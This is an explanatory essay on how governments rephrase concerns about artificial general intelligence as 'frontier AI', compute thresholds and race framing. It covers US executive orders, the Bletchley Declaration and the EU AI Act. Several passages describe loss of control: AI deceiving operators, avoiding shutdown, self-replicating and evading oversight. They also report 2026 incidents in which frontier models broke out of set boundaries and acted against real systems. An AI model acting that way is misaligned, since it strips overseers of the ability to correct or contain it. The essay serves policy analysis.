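# How Governments Reword Concerns About Artificial General Intelligence

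## What the AGI concern is and why officials avoid the word

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say openly that they intend to build AGI, and many researchers and some officials worry about what would happen if they did. Governments have responded with executive orders, statutes, summits and new agencies, but in the resulting texts they mostly write about "frontier AI", models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, AI help with biological weapons, or a race against China. Judging what this rewording gained or lost requires knowing what the original concern was and why officials preferred not to name it.

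### What the words mean

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects this definition and several later ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from "Emerging", equal to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than all skilled people, and placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level. Other definitions set economic thresholds of either $100 billion in profits or 10 percent world economic growth.

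The definitions differ on which people the machine must outperform, whether it must work unsupervised, and whether the test applies to the machine or to the economy around it. A chatbot that answers questions in every field but cannot complete a project would count as a weak AGI under DeepMind's definition but not as AGI under OpenAI's charter. There is no agreed test for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* concludes that testing for AGI and managing it will require a clearer understanding of what the term describes. Legislators have since tried to write their own definitions.

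### Four parts of the concern

In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research, including two members of Congress, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes the discussion. Participants did not agree on a definition of AGI or on when it might arrive, but they broadly agreed on their concerns, which fall into four groups.

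One part of the AGI concern is general capability. A speaker at the roundtable described AGI as cognitive labor that scales, like having millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Expertise would stop being scarce, which could speed up medicine. But even an AI that follows instructions could cause harm, because it could let people without training make biological weapons, which most people have so far lacked the expertise to do.

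Loss of control is the worry that AI systems will act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot reliably stop or correct. METR's briefing includes both an active form, in which a system undermines human oversight, and a passive form, in which people gradually give up that oversight. Roundtable participants expected trouble from systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, since deceiving people or avoiding shutdown can help a system reach almost any goal. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several smaller failures of this kind that happened in July and August 2026, when frontier models broke out of the boundaries set for them and acted against real computer systems.

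Another concern is how fast AI could change. If AI can do AI research, each generation of systems may help build the next one faster, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Institutions that take years to pass a law would face a technology that changes in months. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* on experts who think this loop could bring superintelligence as early as 2027. People who regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, dispute this part of the concern most. They expect slower progress and slow adoption.

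The last part of the concern is irreversibility. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which works only if someone can still do better afterwards. Human extinction is the extreme case, and prominent academics and company executives signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. A mistake could also be permanent with AGI that obeys its operators, because early adopters might gain advantages in research and military power that nobody could later undo. Not every loss of control is permanent, however. The companies involved in the 2026 incidents were able to disclose them afterwards.

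Policies can also address one part of the concern and not another. For example, a rule that makes developers test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon addresses one consequence of general capability, but not the pace of AI research.

### Euphemism, reframing and stand-in

An official who holds this concern but does not want to say "AGI" can use a euphemism, as NASA appears to have done. Its 2021 framework for the ethical use of AI discussed both AGI and "artificial super intelligence" (ASI), and set the goal of peaceful and possibly "symbiotic" coexistence between people and machines. FedScoop's *NASA appears to step back from the term 'artificial general intelligence'* reports that when the outlet asked about that work in 2024, a spokeswoman answered that the terms had evolved, and that AGI and ASI "could now be viewed as generative AI". That term is milder, but it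 does not really mean the same thing. It ordinarily refers to systems that produce text or images, including ones that nobody thinks can match a person at every kind of task. A reader who saw only "generative AI" would have no reason to think about machines that surpass people.

Reframing presents the concern as a different kind of problem. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, officials believe AGI would greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyberattack, so the first country to develop it might be able to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. Officials who frame the concern this way take general capability seriously, but they ask which country will own such a system rather than whether anybody can control it. This framing can also serve other ends. A source in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties*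 (2026) accepted that the competition is real but said people use the race narrative "to unlock" policies that need judging on their own merits, such as overriding state laws or building infrastructure faster.

A stand-in is a measurable feature written into a rule in place of the thing the rule is meant to catch. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can calculate that number from its own records, but it can't determine in the same way whether its model matches people at most cognitive tasks. The threshold relies on a guess that computation and danger will keep rising together.

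The idea of reframing owes much to the political scientist Robert Entman, whose 1993 article *Framing* is still the usual starting point. For Entman, to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy. People who accept the same facts about the same AI models may frame AGI differently. Those who frame it as a control problem find the cause in companies that build what they cannot steer, and the remedy in testing or delay, while those who frame it as a race find the cause in a rival's progress and the remedy in building faster. Entman also stressed that what a frame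 leaves out guides the audience as much as what it includes.

### The reasons for avoiding "AGI"

The fullest on-the-record statement from a senior US official is Ben Buchanan's March 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. Buchanan, who had been special adviser for AI in the Biden White House, said he did not love the term "artificial general intelligence" but expected systems fitting it within a few years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) quotes Klein as saying that "person after person", from AI labs and from government, had told him AGI was about to arrive.

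The conversation also shows a reason to dislike the term, because its definition kept shifting, as Salvaggio (2025) traced in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. At one point AGI meant a system capable of almost any cognitive task, then not quite that but "something like that", and by the end, systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio thought this last description would also fit a calculator. Most participants in the Capitol roundtable likewise felt that the ambiguity makes it harder for policymakers to assess risks and design responses. Companies with money at stake have had the same trouble. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* noted in mid-2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly stuck in contract negotiations over what AGI meant.

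The lack of a definition is a strong reason not to make "AGI" the trigger for a legal duty, because a company could always argue that its model doesn't qualify. It is a weaker reason to avoid the subject, since the people in the Capitol disagreed about the term and still described what they feared. The Federation of American Scientists sensibly concluded that government should define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automate research or operate alone for long periods. These capabilities are also proxies, closer to the concern than a count of operations but much harder to measure.

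The word also sounds like science fiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called superintelligence a "sci-fi-esque" idea even while reporting that it was gaining ground in high-level policy discussions. NASA's framework added to this impression with a passage on "melding" astronauts and machines for long space flights. Few officials give this as their own reason for avoiding the term. The association shows more in how politicians introduce the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders has said that the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world is less outrageous than people thought, and Senator Richard Blumenthal has said that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy".

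A third objection is that AGI is a sales pitch. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) reported that by October 2025 the once-fringe idea was guiding marketing materials as well as policy debates. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the companies' plans seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, welcomed the White House's omission of the term from its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It argued that AGI was undefined and of interest mainly to insiders, and that alarming predictions about it brought the labs more users and revenue. The suspicion is reasonable, because an official who uses the term adopts the vocabulary of the people lobbying him. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described AI executives flooding Washington with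 rival blueprints for superintelligence.

Dropping the word can also suit the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while the company's stated mission was still to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, saw such remarks as an attempt to confuse the issue and avoid regulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the technology is dangerous "whatever you call this".

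Some of the reluctance is probably social. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) blamed a cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington for leaving legislators unprepared. In April 2026, members of Congress raised fears of destruction by AI at a quiet roundtable, along with questions about chatbots and government data, faked pornography, and energy use, according to an account posted by the Office of Rep. Min. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported a remark Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made that October, which suggests that officials who voice the worry without offering a plan risk being called alarmist. None of this proves that anyone kept silent to protect a career.

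### Who holds the concern, and in what words

Officials may also stay silent because they do not share the concern. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports an unnamed policy adviser's impression from June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

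*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used one language model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 members scored high, with no clear split between the parties. The search found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members. The author checked many of the quotations and calls the scores reasonable but noisy, so the totals are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

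The quotations are more informative than the scores. The post lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously, but only four of them say "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" in the quotations it reproduces. Representative Brad Sherman speaks of a new species more intelligent than our own. Senator Elissa Slotkin compares AI with nuclear weapons, and Senator Mike Rounds talks about engineered pandemics. The author classes seven of the 21 as concerned only or mainly with losing a race to China. The author selected these few quotations, so they cannot show how often legislators say "AGI", but they suggest that even those who take the idea seriously tend to use other words.

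Exceptions have become more common. At a House hearing in mid-2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an "AGI Safety Act", and Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a government's loss of control could produce "an independent AGI or ASI actor". Transformer wrote that such a hearing would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Still, it was held by the committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Since September 2026, the executive branch has officially called all AI "Super Intelligence", a term once reserved for the most extreme form of the concern.

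Many security officials now expect AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026; 87 percent had worked or were working for the US government. Sixty-three percent expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035, with "ASI-like" systems about five years later. The "-like" is the survey's own hedge. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which is hard to reconcile with those answers. The respondents do not represent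 officials in general, because 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported both the survey and the Capitol roundtable.

When asked to rank threats to national security, 72 percent of these respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Officials who write about weapons and rivals instead of AGI are therefore not always hiding a different fear, since many of them worry more about misuse.

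## How "frontier AI" became the official term

People used the phrase "frontier AI" before it referred to dangerous machines. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, traces it through news archives to 2018, when China's science minister promised to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues" and a trade magazine credited China with leading "frontier AI research". Both meant cutting-edge work. Between July and November 2023, researchers, companies and then governments began using the phrase for models that needed watching, and officials who might have written "AGI" wrote "frontier AI" instead.

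### From a policy paper to the Bletchley Declaration

The first careful definition came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by 24 researchers (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper called a foundation model (a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) "frontier" if it was highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were enabling a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalized disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore part of the term's meaning from the start, as one of four dangers.

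The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model on the market had such abilities yet. They wanted rules to apply while a model was still in training, before anyone knew whether it had them, so they advised regulators to assume the next generation of leading models might qualify. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because more targeted rules would suit those better. They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI", which EU legislators were already using for a wider class of systems.

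The authors admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Its main weakness is that a regulator must estimate how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules cover it. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims to produce new and broad capabilities, whether or not these are dangerous. Most later official texts defined it in roughly this way.

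The first of them, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), appeared the same month and set out voluntary promises by several companies about testing and security. The promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they applied to no model yet released. The companies agreed to test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself, a test that reflects the worry about losing control of AI. They also agreed to create or join a forum for "frontier AI safety".

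On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (OpenAI, 2023), defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can perform many kinds of tasks. The definition does not mention danger. Taken literally, it also excludes every deployed model, because a deployed model is already one of the existing models it would have to exceed. Yet the Forum admitted only organizations that deploy frontier models, so the founders presumably meant the best few models at the time. Writing in Fortune, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organization that wanted to help write the rules, and perhaps the first real AI lobby.

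In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and on September 7 it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. The ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) explains that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The technology news site UKTN (2023) reported the government's definition of frontier AI that day, and it still included "dangerous capabilities". Making Science Public matched the definition to a blog post published two months earlier, in July, by three of the researchers behind the regulation paper.

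By October the definition no longer required a model to be dangerous. The Government Office for Science (2023) used what it called the government's "chosen definition": highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The office added that such models might be dangerous. The new wording is closer to the companies' definition than to the researchers', and it fixes the flaw in the companies' version by adding "match". The resemblance does not prove that officials borrowed from the Forum.

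Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they adopted the October definition and extended it to some narrow AI that could cause harm, which the July researchers had left out. They named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks, and accepted that the harm could be "catastrophic".

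The declaration does not use the words "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction", but it keeps much of the concern behind them. The definition includes general capability, the text explicitly mentions control, and the governments described the rate of change as "rapid and uncertain". They left out irreversibility, the possibility that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

### Ian Hogarth's two vocabularies

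In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth used some of the strongest language about AI and some of the mildest. In April he published an essay in the *Financial Times*. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) recommended it as insightful "but also terrifying". Hogarth also disliked the term "AGI", but his objection was that it was too weak. Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* quotes him as writing that a "three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity" of what it stands for. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world, and he warned that it could destroy humanity or make it obsolete.

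Hogarth's proposals were as strong as his language. In the essay's ending, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *FT: We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, he urges officials to question AI executives under oath about their timelines for "God-like AGI". He supported significant regulation and a plan to merge the companies into a single organization like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also said he would stop investing in companies that added to the race.

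Two months later the government put Hogarth in charge of its taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes the job as research toward the "safe and reliable development of Foundation Models", along with seizing their opportunities. In the press release, Hogarth said that AI safety had been short of resources. His first progress report, published by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) in September, gives two examples of the risk: AI that approaches human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and AI that gets better at modeling biology could increase biological ones.

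Concern about an intelligence beyond human understanding had become concern about two problems already familiar to a security ministry. The comparison with human ability remained for only one skill. Despite the neutral name, Hogarth recruited people who worked on the original problem. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. One partner, ARC Evals, tested whether models could replicate and adapt without human help. Hogarth also still wanted outsiders to check the companies, which he said should not be "marking their own homework".

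Hogarth's taskforce would measure what models could do. The report doesn't repeat the earlier demand to slow down, or propose any delay in building them. Hogarth now reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and as the chair of a government body he couldn't campaign as a columnist can. His new job explains the change of tone even if his beliefs stayed the same, so the change shouldn't be attributed to vocabulary alone.

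### The prime minister who said "super intelligence"

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak (2023) listed weapons, terrorism and crime among the risks of AI in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He then described a risk that "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through what people sometimes call "super intelligence", a term his officials had avoided. The official transcript prints it as two words, but Sunak meant superintelligence in the usual sense, not the label that the US government adopted for all AI in 2026. He also quoted the 2023 expert statement on the risk of extinction.

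Sunak hedged when he used the word. He called this the "most unlikely but extreme" case, and said that some experts thought it would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, still suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko objected that extrapolation is often no better than guessing, and doubted that thinking so far ahead would achieve much. Officials could avoid this kind of mild ridicule by writing "frontier" instead.

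Sunak named superintelligence, but he drew the same conclusion from it that Hogarth's taskforce had drawn from software and biology, which was to build the capacity to test AI models. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in a statement to the UK Parliament.

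### A guide to choosing the word

People who worried about extreme risks openly discussed which words would work on officials. A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, compares six terms. Its stated aim was to help people trying to improve government policy find a term that was accurate but had no "unnecessarily negative connotations" for their audience.

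| Term | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Fits work on the best models of the moment; suggests discovery; industry already uses it | Leaves out older models that may be dangerous; can make the speaker seem close to industry; suggests colonialism to some |
| Advanced AI | Plain and neutral | Needs a definition; does not separate the leading developers from the rest |
| General-purpose AI | Conveys breadth; sounds less speculative than AGI | Sets a low bar, so that GPT-4 and a future AGI both qualify |
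| AGI | Conveys breadth; some developers state it as their goal | Sounds like science fiction or marketing; attention to it could encourage a race |
| Transformative AI | Avoids hype; covers the combined effect of many narrow systems | Jargon, which experts define differently |
| Superintelligence | Makes clear that the system far exceeds people | Sounds like science fiction; AI could be extremely dangerous without being that much smarter |

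The author preferred the first four for non-specialists and liked "advanced AI" as a default. They mostly set aside other terms, including "God-like AI", for which the post cites Hogarth's essay. In a footnote, the author granted that this phrase may be intuitive and powerful, but warned that the power it suggests might make some people want to build such AI for their own side.

This is good evidence that some of the rewording was deliberate. It is weaker evidence that advocates supplied governments with the word, because the companies had already founded their Forum when the post appeared, and the post describes "frontier" as a term industry had converged on. Some of the reasons for the rewording were also unrelated to appearances. One expert the author consulted distrusted terms such as AGI that suggest a single threshold at which risks suddenly turn catastrophic. A commenter quoted Ilya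 Sutskever, then at OpenAI, who regretted the company's commitment to "AGI" because the term "emphasizes generality above all else". He said GPT-3 was already general, but people wouldn't call a system AGI unless it also had human-level competence.

### A moving frontier and a fixed level

Whether GPT-4 counted as a frontier model depended on the definition and the date. The July 2023 company promises did not cover it, because they applied only to more powerful models. Three months later, the British definition included it as one of the most advanced models of the day. According to the wording guide, GPT-4 would stop being a frontier model once a much more powerful successor came out. By September 2026, when OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-4 had long since lost that status, although it had not become any safer.

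Under the regulation paper's definition, by contrast, a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities would stay in the category even after better models overtook it. Anderljung and colleagues did call frontier AI "a dynamic category", but for other reasons. For example, an ability might stop being dangerous if society got better at defending itself against it.

US officials chose the relative sense when they defined the term a year after Bletchley. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Unlike the British definition, this one indicates how to tell where the frontier is. The word "near" means it also covers models slightly behind the leaders. The memorandum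 deals with danger separately, by directing the Commerce Department to lead voluntary tests of frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy". Legal definitions based on computing power, which came into use in the same period, also make the frontier measurable.

AGI, by contrast, is a level of ability. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI still defines it by comparison with people at work, and that admirers hailed GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap" toward it. People adjust what they mean by AGI, but the standard is still based on human ability. The frontier is whatever the most advanced systems can do, so there would still be one if every company stopped work tomorrow, and if one of them built a superintelligence, that would be the frontier.

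The relative term "frontier AI" is better for deciding which models to inspect this year, because an agency can apply it without settling what intelligence is and before anyone knows what a new model can do. One drawback is that a model can remain dangerous after it falls behind the frontier, when many more people may have access to it. The larger drawback is that the term doesn't specify a point at which testing would no longer be enough, though officials sometimes used it as if it did. According to the European University Institute's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, the policymakers behind the initiatives of autumn 2023 presented frontier AI as bringing humankind to a historical turning point. That is a claim about how capable AI will become, which a definition that only ranks models against each other cannot express.

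### Objections to "frontier"

Other critics objected that the term brought in too much of the concern about AGI. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", that the government had let industry set its agenda, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Making Science Public records a reply from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, that the first proper definition he could find came from the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI.

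The list of authors supports him. Only four of the 24 gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and another four came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. But two of the six lead authors were from OpenAI, and the companies did much to spread the term. The paper warns that rules built on private expertise may favor industry. Stilgoe was probably wrong about who coined the phrase, but he had reason to worry about the companies' influence on its use.

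He also objected to the summit's priorities. He and others held a fringe event on justice, policing, workers' rights and the climate, which a summit on the newest models was likely to neglect. Replacing the word "frontier" would not have helped much, because a summit on "advanced AI" could have had the same agenda.

Gina Helfrich's 2024 commentary *The Harms of Terminology* argues that people should reject "frontier AI", partly because the image of the frontier is tied to the history of colonialism. The wording guide's author had heard the same association from one person. The guide counters with evidence that the word is popular in Washington, at least among Democrats, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to the proposed Endless Frontier Act. That explains why officials would like the term, but it doesn't answer Helfrich, who objects to the heroic picture of the frontier. A better answer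 is that "frontier" has long been an ordinary word for leading research, including in the Chinese reports of 2018, although it still makes a warning sound like an invitation to explore.

### "Advanced" and "general-purpose" AI

"Frontier" never became the only official term. The G7 countries addressed their October 2023 code of conduct to developers of "advanced AI systems", and the US memorandum a year later cited that code but used "frontier" for its own purposes. Forrest points out in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier* that the 2023 US executive order called much the same models "dual-use" foundation models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found that writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. A change of term between two documents therefore does not always mean a change of policy.

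The scientific report backed at the Bletchley summit changed its main term twice. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the countries present supported a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI". The first version, published in May 2024, was about the safety of "advanced AI". The full editions of 2025 and 2026, titled *International AI Safety Report*, use "general-purpose AI".

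The term "general-purpose AI" suits a review of evidence because it still applies to a model after newer ones overtake it. Studies take months, and by the time scientists have examined a model, it is often no longer at the frontier. The category also includes both the systems people already use and a future AGI, so scientists who disagree about whether AGI is near can still write about the same subject. But because the term covers both, readers have to learn from the text whether a given risk comes from today's chatbots or from machines that match human abilities.

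The NASA spokeswoman who told FedScoop that the terms had evolved also explained the dropping of "AGI" by saying that the agency was looking at AI "holistically" and "not just the subparts". On that view, AGI is one part of a larger subject, and NASA has no need to single it out. The agency's 2021 framework had done so because of a growing belief that AI could reach a "tipping point" and fundamentally change how people deal with technology, a possibility that the spokeswoman's explanation leaves out.

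## Compute thresholds as legal stand-ins for AGI

An agency can use the word "frontier" to decide which models to examine, but a company facing a legal duty needs to know whether the duty applies to its own model. Since 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have mostly relied on a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a duty applies. Their texts do not define AGI. Several mention models that escape human control, a central part of the concern about AGI, but use the compute threshold to determine who must act on that risk.

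### Why drafters chose computation

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform while training a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues in detail for using it in law. A company knows the figure early because it plans a large training run carefully and has to pay for the chips. The EU's AI Act relies on this early knowledge. Under *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a company must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, even if training has not finished.

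The figure is also hard to dispute, because anyone with the training records can recalculate it and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. A developer could adjust a model to score lower on a benchmark, but with a given training method it cannot reduce the computation without weakening the model. Cost also rises with computation. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental price, so most universities and startups fall below a threshold that high.

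Compute is much more loosely connected to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. Lower loss usually goes with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is an even weaker stand-in for AGI, since nobody has shown how many operations it would take to match people at most cognitive tasks. Hooker (2024) objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

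### The arithmetic

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple estimate is enough:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

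The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's training compute was nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but 38 percent of the 10^26 that American drafters have preferred. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

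Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would keep roughly 1,000 of these chips busy for a year, and 10^26 would take 10,000. The computation behind notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, so this tenfold gap amounted to only some 20 months of growth. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler do not worry much about small differences in how companies count operations, since an error by a factor of two is equivalent to about six months of growth.

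### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), was the first US attempt to give the concern a legal definition. It calls the models it covers "dual-use foundation models" and defines them in several parts.

Under the order, a dual-use foundation model learns from "broad data", generally through self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human-written labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work "across a wide range of contexts". That phrase is the closest the order comes to the "general" in AGI, and it does not compare the model with people. The parameter minimum is already a stand-in, because it excludes smaller models however dangerous they are.

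The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. This wording resembles the "could" in Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI from three months earlier. Safeguards against misuse do not exempt a model because, as Paul Scharre explained in an annotation for CNAS (2023), developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove that training for a few hundred dollars.

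The three examples of dangerous tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". These match three of the four examples Anderljung and colleagues had given. The fourth was disinformation.

The order's clause on evading control states the AGI concern in legal terms. It covers active loss of control but not the passive form, which involves no deception. It also omits the pace of AI research and the possibility of a permanent mistake. The wording is ambiguous too, since "permitting" could refer to a model that hides its own behavior or to a person who uses a model to hide theirs. The order's list of test results that companies had to report was clearer. It included tests for "self-replication or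 propagation", which only make sense if the concern is the system itself.

However, a model developer's duty to report depended on the amount of computation used in training, not on these clauses. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers did not have to assess whether their models could deceive anyone. The biological threshold even covered specialized models that hardly meet the definition's requirement of working across a wide range of contexts. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in under 12 days.

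### A reporting duty under a defense law

Congress had not passed a law on advanced AI, so the White House based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The White House therefore had to reword the concern again to fit the statute.

The rule Commerce proposed that September (Federal Register, 2024) is mostly about military supply. Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and satellites will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive, and that the government must know whether to "stimulate development" of them. It treated unpredictable behavior as a reliability problem in defense products. Hostile use of the models is the last of the main reasons it gave, and self-replication appears only in a list of tests under that reason. An official who feared losing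 control of AI could still have learned something useful from the reports, but a reader of the legal justification would conclude that the government mainly worried about having too few good models.

Commerce had already sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. The proposed rule would have made reporting quarterly, with 30 days to answer follow-up questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule would have let officials ask about a model but not stop anyone from training or releasing it.

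The rule never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among 78 revocations, and its opening statement of purpose does not mention AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations to train.

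### Europe's "systemic risk"

The EU used computation differently. Article 51 of its AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is the same relative standard as the British definition of frontier AI.

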